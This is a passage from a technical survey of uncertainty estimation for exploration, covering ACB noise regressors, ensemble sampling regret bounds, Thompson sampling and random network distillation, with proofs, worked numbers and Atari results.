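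The gap widens in larger ensembles. With 128 regressors, the middle 90% of outcomes runs from 0.90 to 1.10 widths for the root mean square and from 2.27 to 3.54 widths for the maximum. Relative to the median, the maximum's range is more than twice as wide. This matters for the video-game version of ACB, because Ash and colleagues divide its bonuses by a running estimate of their standard deviation. The division cancels any constant factor, including the maximum's safety factor, and leaves only the relative errors. Ash and colleagues report no comparison with the root mean square, so it is unknown how much the choice matters in a game.

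The maximum is convenient in proofs because it reaches the width with high probability without a separate scaling constant. For measuring the width, as in error bars or visit counts, the root mean square is better because its square is unbiased and it uses every regressor. The maximum depends on a single regressor, which may be the one that gradient descent fit worst. The absolute value of a single prediction is adequate only if the algorithm redraws its noise often. The signed mean is useful mainly as a check, since a value far from zero suggests a fault in the fitting.

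### One input or every input

All these probabilities apply to an input chosen without reference to the noise, not to every possible input at once. The weight vectors of M regressors span at most M dimensions, so if there are more features than regressors, some direction is perpendicular to all of them. For an input in that direction, every prediction is exactly zero, and so are the maximum and the root mean square, although the true width is positive. With 128 regressors and a million features, the subspace of such directions has at least 999,872 dimensions. An input fixed in advance is unlikely to lie close to that subspace relative to its width, which is why the dimension does not appear in the lemma, but this guarantee does not cover inputs chosen using the same noise.

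This failure can occur in ensemble sampling. Each member of the ensemble fits the real rewards plus its own noise, and in each round the program picks a member at random and takes the option for which that member predicts the highest reward. Janz and colleagues prove that with d/2 members or fewer, where d is the number of features, there are linear bandits in which the program loses at least a quarter of a unit of reward per round, forever, with probability at least one half. In their example, the options are all the vectors of length at most 1, so the option with the highest predicted reward points along the chosen member's weight vector. The members' weights start in a subspace of at most d/2 dimensions, so the program tries only options in that subspace and never receives data about the rest of the space.

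To cover every direction, the usual proof applies a bound like the lemma to a fine grid of directions and shows that nearby directions behave alike. The number of grid points is exponential in d, and the required M grows with the logarithm of that number, so M grows in proportion to d. Janz and colleagues show that an ensemble of order d log T is sufficient. They require only that a tenth of the members exceed one fortieth of the width in each direction, and they compensate for the low threshold by multiplying the noise by 40. Their theorem still requires 2,000 d log(T/δ) members, which is over a million for 30 features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/10,000. The large constant comes from the method of proof and does not indicate how many members are needed in practice.

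Reused labels influence later choices, so the predictions are no longer exactly normal. Janz and colleagues handle this by treating each member's accumulated noise in a fixed direction as a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, observed at times that depend on the data. The members share these times, but their random walks are independent. The proof needs Gaussian labels. They conjecture that coin flips behave similarly, though coin flips can do worse in a small example. After two visits to an input, two flips cancel with probability one half, so 8 regressors fitted without a penalty all predict exactly zero once in 256 cases. With normal labels, the maximum falls below even half the width only about once in 2,000.

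Hwang and Oh (2026) reduce the sufficient ensemble size to order d log d + d log log T in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* by redrawing the noise whenever the matrix S has grown by a set factor in some direction. Between redraws S changes little, so a much coarser grid of directions is enough. In a simulation with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, they used 178 members instead of 553. Both numbers come from the formulas with the large constants left out. Regret was comparable, and the running time fell from 0.259 to 0.180 seconds. The lazy version of ACB, which Ash and colleagues analyse for a fixed set of options, also redraws its labels only occasionally.

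### When the regressors are not independent

Adding regressors protects against small estimates only if their errors differ. Regressors that share their inputs and features are still independent, given those inputs, as long as each has its own labels and its own random start. Shared labels, or shared layers that train on all the labels together, make the regressors correlated. Tu notes that dependence can only make the expected maximum smaller. If the regressors are identical, the expected maximum is 0.80 widths however many there are.

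Suppose that 8 predictions are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The probability that all of them fall below half the width is 0.05% when ρ is 0, 0.2% when it is 0.5, 7% when it is 0.9 and 38% when it is 1. Moderate correlation does limited harm, but a correlation of 0.9 removes most of the protection against estimates that are too small by chance. Correlation also makes the root mean square more variable. Its square remains unbiased, but has the same variance as with M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ²) independent regressors. For M = 8, this is 2.9 regressors when ρ is 0.5 and 1.2 when it is 0.9.

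Larger ensembles recover only part of the loss. In *A sharp lower-tail bound for Gaussian maxima with application to bootstrap methods*, Lopes and Yao study the largest signed value among N standard normal variables whose correlations are at most ρ₀. For independent variables, this maximum is close to √(2 log N) when N is large. They bound the probability that the maximum falls below a given fraction of that level, for any fraction smaller than √(1 − ρ₀), which is 0.71 for correlations up to 0.5 and 0.32 for correlations up to 0.9. If the correlation comes from one random component common to all the regressors, the maximum still grows with N, but only through the part that the regressors don't share. One can estimate the correlation by refitting the whole ensemble several times with new random labels and comparing the members' predictions on the same input across the refits. One fitted ensemble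 isn't enough, because a component common to all its members shifts their predictions together without changing how much they disagree.

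## What can be proved when the estimates guide decisions

A bonus that is too small can make an optimistic program permanently stop choosing the best option. Suppose the best option has a true mean of 0.6 but has averaged 0.4 over four trials, while a rival tried many times has settled at an average of 0.5. After four trials the width is about 0.5, and a bonus of that size leads the program to try the best option again and correct the estimate. If unlucky labels reduce the bonus to 0.05, the best option's average plus its bonus is only 0.45, which is below the rival's average. If the program keeps its old labels, it then chooses the rival forever and loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

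Ash and colleagues therefore require a bonus to be at least γ₁ widths for the best option and at most γ₂ widths for every option. The lower bound need not hold for the other options, because underestimating a bad option only makes the program avoid it.

### From the bonus to a regret bound

The proof starts by bounding the error in the estimated rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ridge regression estimate of every option's mean reward stays within β widths of the true mean in every round, where β grows like √(d log T) for d features and T rounds. This is larger than the constant 2.36 from LinUCB's formula, which assumes independent payoffs. The payoffs here are not independent because the program uses earlier rewards to pick its options.

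Let a* be the best option and a the option that the program chooses in some round. Three inequalities hold:

- reward(a*) ≤ estimate(a*) + β width(a*), because the estimate is accurate to within β widths
- estimate(a*) + bonus(a*) ≤ estimate(a) + bonus(a), because the program chose a
- estimate(a) ≤ reward(a) + β width(a), again because the estimate is accurate

Adding them up gives

regret in the round ≤ bonus(a) + β width(a) + [β width(a*) − bonus(a*)].

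The term in square brackets could add to the regret in every round, because the width of the best option can stay large for as long as the program doesn't try it. If γ₁ is at least β, the term is zero or negative and can be dropped. The regret is then at most (γ₂ + β) width(a), which depends only on the chosen option. So the program can incur large regret only by choosing an option with a large width, and choosing it makes the width smaller.

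It remains to add up the widths. Trying an option with squared width v multiplies the determinant of S by 1 + v. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant grows from λᵈ to at most (λ + T/d)ᵈ, so the sum of log(1 + v) over all rounds is at most d log(1 + T/(λd)). When λ is at least 1, v is at most 1 and therefore less than 2 log(1 + v). The squared widths then add up to at most 2d log(1 + T/(λd)), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

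R(T) ≤ (γ₂ + β) √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

With 50 features and λ = 1, the square root is 2,303 for 10,000 rounds, or an average width of 0.23 per round. Over a million rounds, the average falls to 0.03.

LinUCB uses the exact width, so γ₁ = γ₂ = β and its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms. ACB multiplies the largest absolute prediction by β, and the randomness of this maximum weakens its guarantee. With 32 regressors, the maximum is at least the width for the best option in all 10,000 rounds with probability 95%. With 50 options, the regressors make 16 million predictions over those rounds, and with probability 95% none exceeds 5.9 widths. So γ₁ is β and γ₂ is 5.9β, which makes the regret bound about three and a half times as large as LinUCB's. For A options, the ratio of γ₂ to γ₁ grows like √log(AT/δ), which accounts for the factor √log A in ACB's regret.

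The theorem describes how regret grows but is a poor prediction of its size. For the bandit that Ash and colleagues simulate, with λ = 1, the bound on regret over 10,000 rounds is about 68,000, although always choosing a bad option would lose only 5,000. The bound falls below the worst possible loss after roughly ten million rounds.

### Labels that have already influenced choices

The calculation above treats the predictions as normally distributed given the data, which is correct if the program redraws every label in every round. If it keeps its labels, it tends to abandon options whose labels average near zero. Options with a large average get more trials, and the new labels usually pull the average down. So small averages are more common among abandoned options than the normal distribution implies.

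For options that share no features, Ash and colleagues solve this with a "reward tape", a device from bandit theory. In the analysis, the program draws all its labels in advance, writes them on a separate tape for each option, and reads the nth entry on its nth visit to that option. The program behaves as before, but the average of the first n entries now has exactly the right distribution for every fixed n. The program's choices only determine which n it has reached, so it is enough for the bounds to hold for all T possible values of n at once. This raises the required ensemble size only by a logarithm.

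When options share features, the prediction for one option also depends on how often the program has tried each of the others. There are about Tᴬ combinations of counts. Covering them all in the same way would require a number of regressors proportional to A and would raise the upper bound on the bonus.

Ash and colleagues prove a different result for each way of drawing the labels. The table leaves out constants everywhere, and logarithms of T and 1/δ in the regret.

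| Labels | Setting | Regret | Regressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn every round | Linear bandit, options may change | d√(T log A) | log(T/δ) |
| Redrawn rarely | Linear bandit, fixed options | d√(T log A) | log(AT/δ) |
| Drawn once | Separate options | A√T | log(T/δ) |

The regret of A√T for separate options is a factor of √A above what simple count-based bonuses achieve. This extra factor comes from the proof's use of a β of order √A, not from the kept labels. A β of that size is appropriate for shared features, but the estimates of separate options are accurate to within a number of widths that grows only logarithmically.

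In the version that redraws rarely, the program chooses an option after each redraw and repeats it for a number of rounds inversely proportional to its squared bonus. If the largest prediction is two widths, this increases the option's effective number of trials by about 27%. The program doesn't update its estimates during these rounds, so each decision uses labels that are independent of the data used to make it. Every block of repetitions raises the determinant of S, and because the determinant can grow only by a limited amount, the number of redraws is at most of order d log(AT/δ) log T. The constants are again large. For 50 separate options, λ = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 66,000 redraws in 10,000 rounds, which is no restriction, and 156,000 in a million rounds.

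### What the simulation tests

Ash and colleagues ran a simulation in the only setting where they have a proof for labels drawn once. It had 50 options, one with a mean reward of 0.75 and the rest with 0.25, and the reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. They ran 100 independent trials for each ensemble size. Larger ensembles helped up to a point, both with exact least squares and with gradient descent that averages the weights over many steps. Their explanation for the limit, based on the upper bound, is that a very large ensemble produces too many exaggerated bonuses.

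In this bandit, a program that tried each option once would lose 24.5 in total and then identify the best option with a probability of at least 99%. The simulation therefore mainly tests whether the bonus is large enough to make the program try the best option at all. The totals of the other options settle at about 0.25, so the program would never try the best option if its initial bonus were below that. With λ = 1, a bonus multiplier of 1 and a single regressor, this would happen in roughly 20% of runs. With eight regressors, the probability drops to about two in a million.

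A smaller multiplier makes the ensemble size matter much more. If the multiplier is 0.1, the largest prediction has to reach 2.5 widths. The probability that it falls short is 90% with eight regressors and 4% with 256. Because Ash and colleagues tuned the multiplier, the simulation does not identify one ensemble size as best in general. It also doesn't test kept labels when options share features, the case their proof leaves open.

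### One optimistic draw now and then

Some algorithms explore without ensuring that the bonus is large enough in every round. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one model at random from the posterior and chooses the option that is best under that model. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) presents an algorithm meant to approximate it. In the linear bandit, the drawn weights are the estimated weights plus a normal random vector with covariance proportional to S⁻¹. Apart from its scale, this vector has the same distribution as the weights of one noise regressor in ACB. Thompson sampling keeps the sign of this vector's prediction, so the noise can lower an option's estimated value as well as raise it.

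A standard normal variable exceeds 1 with probability 16%. If the noise is scaled up by β, each draw therefore has at least that chance of being optimistic, meaning that the best reward it predicts is at least as high as the best true reward. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, prove that if every draw in an algorithm of this type is optimistic with probability at least p and stays within b widths of the estimate, regret is at most of order (b/p)√(dT), up to logarithmic factors. A constant p is therefore enough, provided that each round uses a fresh draw. At 16% per round, an optimistic draw takes about six rounds on average to appear, and takes more than 20 with probability 3%.

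The distance b determines the rest of the bound. A random vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d, so over all possible directions b is of order β√d and the regret is of order d^(3/2)√T. If there are only A options, the noise has to stay small just for those, so the factor √d becomes √log A and the regret is of order d√(T log A). Hwang and Oh note that the second bound is better as long as A is smaller than about eᵈ, which is about ten trillion for 30 features.

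LinPHE, the algorithm in *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, also needs only a constant chance of optimism and has the same regret of order d√(T log A). Ash and colleagues point out that its guarantee is for expected regret and does not cover redrawing only rarely. With one regressor, a draw is usually not optimistic, and a program that redraws rarely would act on it for many rounds. Taking the maximum over an ensemble makes such draws rare enough that the program can keep each draw for a while.

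LSVI-PHE, which Ishfaq and colleagues published in 2021, combines a maximum over random regressors with fresh noise. It is designed for linear Markov decision processes, a model of reinforcement learning in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Ash and colleagues say their own analysis requires fewer regressors by a factor of log A, because it requires optimism only for the best option.

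### How large an ensemble has to be if it keeps its noise

Ensemble sampling approximates Thompson sampling, but each of its M members keeps the same noise throughout, so the probability p is now the fraction of members that are optimistic. If no member is optimistic, picking another member doesn't help.

Lu and Van Roy claimed that the ensemble needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Their theorem requires (4A/ε²) log(4AT/ε³) members to keep the loss per round from exceeding Thompson sampling's by more than a fraction ε of the gap between the best and the worst option. With A = 50 options, T = 10,000 rounds and ε = 1%, that is 57 million members, whereas Thompson sampling would make only 10,000 draws. Qin and colleagues also pointed out an error in the proof, which Lu and Van Roy confirmed in a revised manuscript. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), by Qin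 and colleagues, gives a correct bound, but only for Bayesian regret, which is an average over problems drawn from the prior. This bound matches Thompson sampling's once the ensemble has about AT/d members. For the same numbers of options and rounds, and d = 10 features, that is 50,000 members, which is still five per round.

The table shows how the requirement has fallen since then, again without constants, and without logarithms in the regret.

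| Result | Members | Regret | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* | AT/d | √(dT) | Bayesian regret |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d log T | d^(5/2)√T | Random sign added to the noise |
| Lee and Oh, 2024 | A log T | d^(3/2)√T | Finitely many options |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d log T | d^(3/2)√T | Gaussian noise |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d log d + d log log T | d^(3/2)√T, or d√(T log A) | Occasional redraws |

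Lee and Oh's requirement is practical only for short lists of options. Approximating a continuous set, such as all vectors of length at most 1, would require A to grow exponentially with d.

The difference between d^(5/2) and d^(3/2) comes from p. In their 2023 proof, Janz and colleagues give each member's noise a random sign and show that at least one member is optimistic. With M members and two signs, p could be as low as 1/(2M), where M is of order d log T. The 2026 proof shows that at least a tenth of the members are optimistic, which makes p a constant.

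Hwang and Oh are the first to obtain the better bound for finitely many options with ensemble sampling. Bounding the noise for A separate options is simple when the noise is fresh, but kept noise and past choices depend on each other. Their redraws limit this dependence to periods in which S changes little. Redrawing also helps when a program doesn't know T in advance and has to enlarge its ensemble as it runs. With earlier methods, the program usually restarts and discards its data. With redraws, it can add members at the next redraw and keep everything it has observed.

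The 2023 paper also contains a result about ACB, although it doesn't mention the method. In a remark, Janz and colleagues consider a program that takes the maximum over all members and both signs instead of picking one at random. The larger of a prediction and its negative is its absolute value, so this is ACB with labels drawn once, except that the labels are uniform instead of normal. The program always uses the most optimistic member, which removes the factor 1/p and gives regret of order d^(3/2)√T with d log T members. Labels drawn once therefore have a guarantee in the linear bandit, but it needs more regressors and allows higher regret than the one Ash and colleagues prove for fresh labels. Janz and colleagues leave open whether taking the maximum is better than picking at random or only easier to analyse.

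ACB with labels drawn once also fails in the same way as ensemble sampling with d/2 members or fewer. In the same example, its regressors and reward estimate never leave the subspace in which the regressors start. Redrawing the artificial labels of the warm start gives the regressors new directions, so the versions of ACB that redraw these labels can leave that subspace.

### What remains unproved for neural networks

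Thompson sampling has a simple closed form in the linear bandit, and Janz and colleagues concede that ensemble sampling has no clear advantage there. They use the linear case to test methods used with neural networks, where the posterior has no such formula. The proofs for ACB only partly carry over to neural networks, because several of their steps fail.

The features of a neural network change during training, so a label fitted to an input's old features no longer contributes the right outer product to S. The argument that the widths shrink also assumes a matrix that only grows. Gradient descent solves the regression only approximately. In the video-game version, Ash and colleagues add the bonus to the reward and train a policy network on the sum. The network doesn't pick the action with the highest estimate plus bonus, so the second of the three inequalities has no direct equivalent. The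 ensemble is also far smaller than the theory of kept noise requires, with 128 regressors for more than a million features. This may not cause failure in practice, since the states of a game don't fill all those dimensions, but no theorem gives the number of regressors needed for the states that do occur.

The results extend only partly beyond linear models. Janz and colleagues (2023) expected their method to extend to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, which keeps the features fixed, but did not carry this out. Sun and colleagues (2025) proved regret of order d^(3/2)√T with A log T members for generalised linear models, in which the expected reward is a fixed nonlinear function of a weighted sum. Adding noise to the rewards may also be the wrong choice in nonlinear models. Janz and colleagues cite their own earlier work as showing that one should instead perturb the loss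 function, which is equivalent to perturbing the rewards only when the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian.

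## Random networks as targets

Random network distillation (RND) uses the output of a fixed random network as the training label, instead of noise. Because this label is a function of the input, a capable predictor can learn to reproduce it, and RND measures novelty by the prediction's error instead of its size.

Burda and colleagues supported the method mainly with its video game scores. In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues prove that the expected error is at least as large as a Bayesian posterior variance.

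### The algorithm

The target network f takes an observation x, such as a game screen, and returns a list of k numbers. Its weights keep their random starting values throughout. The predictor network f̂ takes the same observation and also returns k numbers, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

the sum of the squared gaps over the k outputs. The bonus for a new observation is this same quantity. Computing it takes one pass through each network, with no matrix to store and no record of past visits.

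In the video-game version, the program repeats three steps:

1. It plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game, and computes the bonus for each action from the screen that follows it.
2. It divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which is the discounted sum of future bonuses.
3. It trains the policy on the game's rewards and the bonuses, and trains the predictor on a sample of the new screens.

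The program computes the bonus before it trains the predictor on the screen, so the bonus for a new screen is based on the predictor's full initial error. The division in step 2 keeps bonuses on a similar scale across games and stages of training, so a bonus of 1 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of uncertainty.

The inputs need normalising too, because a frozen target can't adjust its weights to their scale as an ordinary network can. Burda and colleagues subtract each pixel's running mean, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They initialise the means and standard deviations by letting a random player take some steps before training. Suppose the target multiplies a single feature by a weight w, and the feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.001. A predictor that always returns 0.5w has an average squared error of w²/1,000,000,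 so every input looks familiar. After normalisation the feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the best constant prediction has an average squared error of w². *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names this dependence on how the random network is set up as one of two serious drawbacks of RND. The other is that the bonus fades as the predictor adapts.

Burda and colleagues first checked the idea in the experiment on handwritten digits mentioned earlier. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and varied the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. The zeros stood for situations that a program has seen many times, and the other digit stood for rare ones. As the other digit's share of the training data grew, the error on unseen images of that digit fell.

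### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

- The training data include few similar inputs.
- The correct answer is partly random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or its class of functions is too limited to fit the target.
- The training procedure fails to find the best predictor in that class.

Of the causes of prediction error, only a lack of similar data is a reason to explore. RND uses a deterministic target to remove error caused by randomness, and so avoids the noisy-television problem, in which exploring agents are attracted to unpredictable events. It also removes error caused by an inadequate model if the predictor's architecture can represent the target network. Training is still imperfect, so part of the error on any input may come from the optimiser rather than the data.

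The labels are also slightly less fixed than the description suggests, because the running means and standard deviations used for normalisation keep changing as the program plays. Later in the run, the target network receives a slightly different input for the same screen, so its output changes too.

An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its own input, also has a deterministic target, but the network may be unable to reproduce it. Burda and colleagues used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the bonus and left everything else unchanged. The resulting player did worse than RND but better than one with no bonus.

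### The error is not a visit count

Without label noise, a trained linear predictor has errors only in directions missing from the training data. Let the target be x′w*, with random weights w*, and let the predictor start from random weights w₀. Gradient descent without a penalty changes the predictor's weights only in directions spanned by the training inputs, and at convergence it matches the target exactly in those directions. In the other directions, the initial difference w₀ − w* remains. If each coordinate of this difference has variance 1, the expected squared error at x is the squared length of the part of x outside the span of the training inputs.

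In the earlier bandit where the program has tried only (1, 0), the option (0.6, 0.8) has an expected squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. This error is the same after one trial of (1, 0) as after 99. The error of a fully trained linear predictor can therefore reveal a direction without data, but it doesn't depend on how often the program has tried the other directions.

In practice, predictors are not fully trained, so their error on an input depends on how much they have trained on it. Noise targets estimate the squared elliptical width with λ = 1. The table compares this squared width with the squared error of three predictors for a separate option. Two of these predictors remove a fixed fraction of the remaining error at each visit.

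| Trials | Squared width | Fully trained | 10% removed per visit | 1% removed per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 | under 0.000000001 | 0.14 |

The programmer chooses how much the predictor trains per visit, and this choice greatly affects the bonus. Burda and colleagues had to control it when they increased the number of parallel games. With 32 copies of the game, the predictor trained on all the screens. With 128 copies it trained on a quarter of the screens, and with 1,024 copies on about 3%, so that its batches stayed the same size. Otherwise the bonuses might have faded before the policy could learn to exploit them.

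Adding noise to the labels restores the dependence on the number of visits. Suppose each label is x′w* plus a fresh standard normal draw, and the fit penalises the distance from w₀ with strength λ. If weights are measured relative to w*, this is the earlier regression on noise, with w₀ − w* as the random start.

If each coordinate of w₀ − w* has variance 1/λ, the standard deviation of the gap between the prediction and the noise-free target equals the elliptical width. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* uses labels of this mixed kind in neural networks. Its analysis assumes that the label distributions of different states are independent. According to the paper, this may be false because a network can give similar states similar distributions.

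### The results of 2018

The best-known test of RND was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. A random player finds the key in the first room only once every few hundred thousand steps. Earlier methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state had explored about half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

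Burda and colleagues trained players on about two billion frames per run. They compared RND with PPO without any bonus, where PPO is a standard method for training policies. They also tested a bonus based on the error in predicting the next screen's random features from the current screen and action. The table gives the mean final scores, along with the best previous results and average human scores they list.

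| Game | RND | PPO alone | Next-screen prediction | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

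RND made a large difference in three of the six games. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, it was the first method to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One of the longer runs visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. In Pitfall!, no method found a positive reward.

The most direct evidence that the bonus works comes from players that received no game rewards. They found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one found 21. These players did best when the return from bonuses continued after a "game over". If it stopped there, a player would risk losing all future bonuses by exploring a dangerous new passage. The return from the game's own rewards still has to stop at a game over, or the player could collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat. RND therefore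 predicts the two returns separately and adds the predictions.

The scores also depend on factors unrelated to random targets. Raising the discount factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999, which gives distant rewards more weight, greatly improved the results. When Burda and colleagues ran their best setting with ten new random seeds, the results differed considerably from the earlier five-seed average. They suspect that chance decisions, such as whether to leave the first room to the left or the right, largely determine the outcome, though the earlier runs also used an older version of the code.

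The method could not reliably complete the level. The level has six locked doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, but each works only once, so the player has to save two keys for the final two doors and pass up the quick rewards behind the others. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was enough for exploring short-term decisions but gave too little incentive for a plan of this length.

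### Why the expected error is at least the posterior variance

A high game score does not show that the error is the right size as an estimate of uncertainty. To judge its size, Ciosek and colleagues compare the error with the posterior variance of a Bayesian algorithm whose prior is the distribution of the random target.

The procedure draws B random networks, runs each on the training inputs to obtain labels, and fits a separate predictor to each network's labels. The uncertainty estimate at a new input is the mean of the squared errors of the B predictors, each averaged over the network's outputs. Random network distillation (RND) is close to the case B = 1, except that it trains on a stream of data and sums over the outputs instead of averaging.

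Consider a single output and suppose that the target f is a draw from a Gaussian process. Let h be the predictor and m(x) the posterior mean of f(x), given the labels. The error at a new input x splits into two parts:

f(x) − h(x) = [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − h(x)].

The predictor knows the target only through the labels. Given those labels, the first bracket has mean zero and is independent of the second, so their product averages to zero. Squaring both sides and taking the expectation gives

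E[(f(x) − h(x))²] = v(x) + E[(m(x) − h(x))²],

where v(x) is the posterior variance from the earlier formula for Gaussian processes. The last term cannot be negative, so the expected squared error is at least v(x). This is a bias-variance split, and the last term includes both the predictor's systematic mistakes and the scatter from its own random starting weights.

The inequality holds for both good and bad predictors. In the earlier example, every function value has variance 1 and one is measured exactly. The table gives the expected squared error at two inputs, one whose function value has covariance 0.9 with the measured value and one whose function value has covariance 0.1 with it.

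| Prediction | Covariance 0.9 | Covariance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| The measured value itself | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |

The posterior mean attains the bound in both columns. Always predicting zero also satisfies the bound, but it gives the same uncertainty estimate for both inputs, so the estimate doesn't show where the data are. A bound of this kind protects against overconfidence, but ruling out estimates that never fall requires a second result.

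For networks of finite width, v(x) needs a different definition because their outputs are not exactly Gaussian. In the split, it becomes the average posterior variance under the network's actual distribution. This can be smaller than the value from the Gaussian formula, which is the error of the best linear prediction from the labels, because a nonlinear predictor may do better. In the extreme case where the labels determine all the target's weights, the posterior variance is zero, and a predictor can copy the target everywhere without violating the theorem.

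### How far the guarantee reaches

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* claims in its abstract that the estimates "never underestimate" the posterior uncertainty. The split proves this only for the expected value over random targets, not for each draw. With the best possible predictor, the error is normal with mean zero and variance v(x), so its square is below v(x) in 68% of draws, as with a single noise regressor. Even the mean of ten independent squared errors is below v(x) 56% of the time. An estimate can therefore be conservative on average but too small in most draws, because a few large errors raise the average.

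A finite ensemble therefore needs a correction for spread. Let V be the variance of one squared error. The mean of B independent squared errors has variance V/B, and by Chebyshev's inequality it falls more than √(V/(Bδ)) below its expectation with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

mean squared error + √(V/(Bδ)) ≥ v(x).

An upper bound on V can replace V. The square root is needed for the units to match. If all network outputs double, the squared errors and v(x) increase fourfold but V increases sixteenfold, so a correction proportional to V itself would depend on the scale of the outputs.

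This correction is large. For the best predictor V is 2v(x)², so with B = 10 and δ = 5% the correction is 2v(x), although 0.61 v(x) would be enough if the errors were exactly normal. With B = 1 and one output, Chebyshev's inequality requires a correction of 6.3 v(x). V is also unknown, so a program has to estimate it from the same few errors. With a single pair of networks, there is no spread between pairs to estimate it from.

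Several outputs per network can make up for a small B. If a network has 512 outputs with independent errors, the mean squared error has a standard deviation of 6% of v(x) and exceeds 0.9 v(x) with probability 95%. The outputs share their hidden layers, but Zanger and colleagues prove that they are independent in infinitely wide networks. In finite networks, even a little dependence greatly reduces the benefit of extra outputs. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, 512 outputs are equivalent to about 84 independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.3 they are equivalent to 11.

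The prior is a more serious limitation than the spread, because adding networks does not correct it. The theorem compares the error with the uncertainty of someone who believes that the true function looks like a random network. Suppose the values of a random network at two inputs have covariance 0.99, while the values of the quantity we want to predict have covariance 0.5, all with variance 1. After a measurement at one input, the posterior variance at the other is 0.02 under the network's prior and 0.75 under the correct one. An estimate of 0.02 would be conservative under the network's prior but still far too small. For the flats, this could happen if roof damage changes only a few pixels of a photograph and hardly affects the random network's output, but changes the price a great deal.

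The theorem also does not directly apply to the model that predicts the real labels. That model may have a different architecture, stop training early or make systematic mistakes. Its error can be large even where the random-target estimate is small.

### Why the error shrinks with more data

Besides the lower bound, Ciosek and colleagues give a concentration result showing that the estimates converge to zero as the numbers of training inputs and target-predictor pairs grow. The result holds if the predictors can fit their training labels however large the dataset becomes, and if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The predictors must also have bounded outputs and be Lipschitz continuous with some constant L, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr.

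A predictor that is smooth and fits the labels has limited error near the training inputs. Suppose the target and the predictor are both Lipschitz with constant L, the predictor matches the target exactly at a training input, and a new input lies within r of that one. Each function changes by at most Lr between the two inputs, so their gap at the new input is at most 2Lr and the squared error is at most 4L²r². With L = 1 and r = 0.1, that limit is 0.04. The bound doesn't apply to a predictor that outputs zero everywhere, because it doesn't fit the labels.

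The argument also suggests that convergence can be slow. Halving the distance to the nearest training input in d dimensions takes about 2ᵈ times as many evenly spread inputs, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which helps, but nobody knows the relevant dimension in advance. Another weakness is that the result requires a single constant L for all dataset sizes, but a network could become steeper as it has to match more labels.

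The concentration result gives no upper limit on the error outside the training distribution. Unfamiliar inputs can be detected without one, as long as the errors on familiar inputs fall low enough that the errors on unfamiliar inputs are clearly larger.

### The image tests of 2020

Ciosek and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimates on typical computer-vision tasks and report that the estimates outperform those from deep ensembles. They evaluated how well the estimates detect images unlike the training data and how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

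Detection depends only on how the estimates rank the images, so multiplying all the estimates by ten or squaring them would not change the result. Calibration also depends on the size of the estimates, so it is the stricter test. Passing either test does not show that the error exceeds the posterior variance.

Random targets have a clear advantage when only one network measures uncertainty, because a single predictor's error can be measured on hundreds of random outputs, while an ensemble of one has no other member to disagree with. However, a deep ensemble also classifies the images, while a random-target predictor only estimates uncertainty, so its user must also train a classifier. Training one classifier and one predictor takes about as much computation as training an ensemble of two, if the networks are of similar size.

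The concentration result assumes that predictors can fit their targets, which a user can check from the training loss. A large error on a new image may come from an inadequate network or optimiser if the loss stays high, but missing data is the more plausible explanation if the loss is near zero. The assumption is harder to satisfy on large datasets, so a good fit on a small one doesn't show that predictors can fit a large one equally well.

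More recently, Zanger and colleagues (2026) compared the RND error with the variance of a deep ensemble on synthetic data with ten training points and three features. The two became closer as the networks became wider.

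## How the error relates to ensemble disagreement and Bayesian posteriors

For any fitting method that is linear in the labels, deep ensembles and RND measure the same thing, even though an ensemble trains on real labels and RND trains on the outputs of a random function. The real labels shift all the ensemble's members equally, so they cancel out of the members' disagreement, leaving only each member's error in fitting a random function.

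### Why ensemble members disagree

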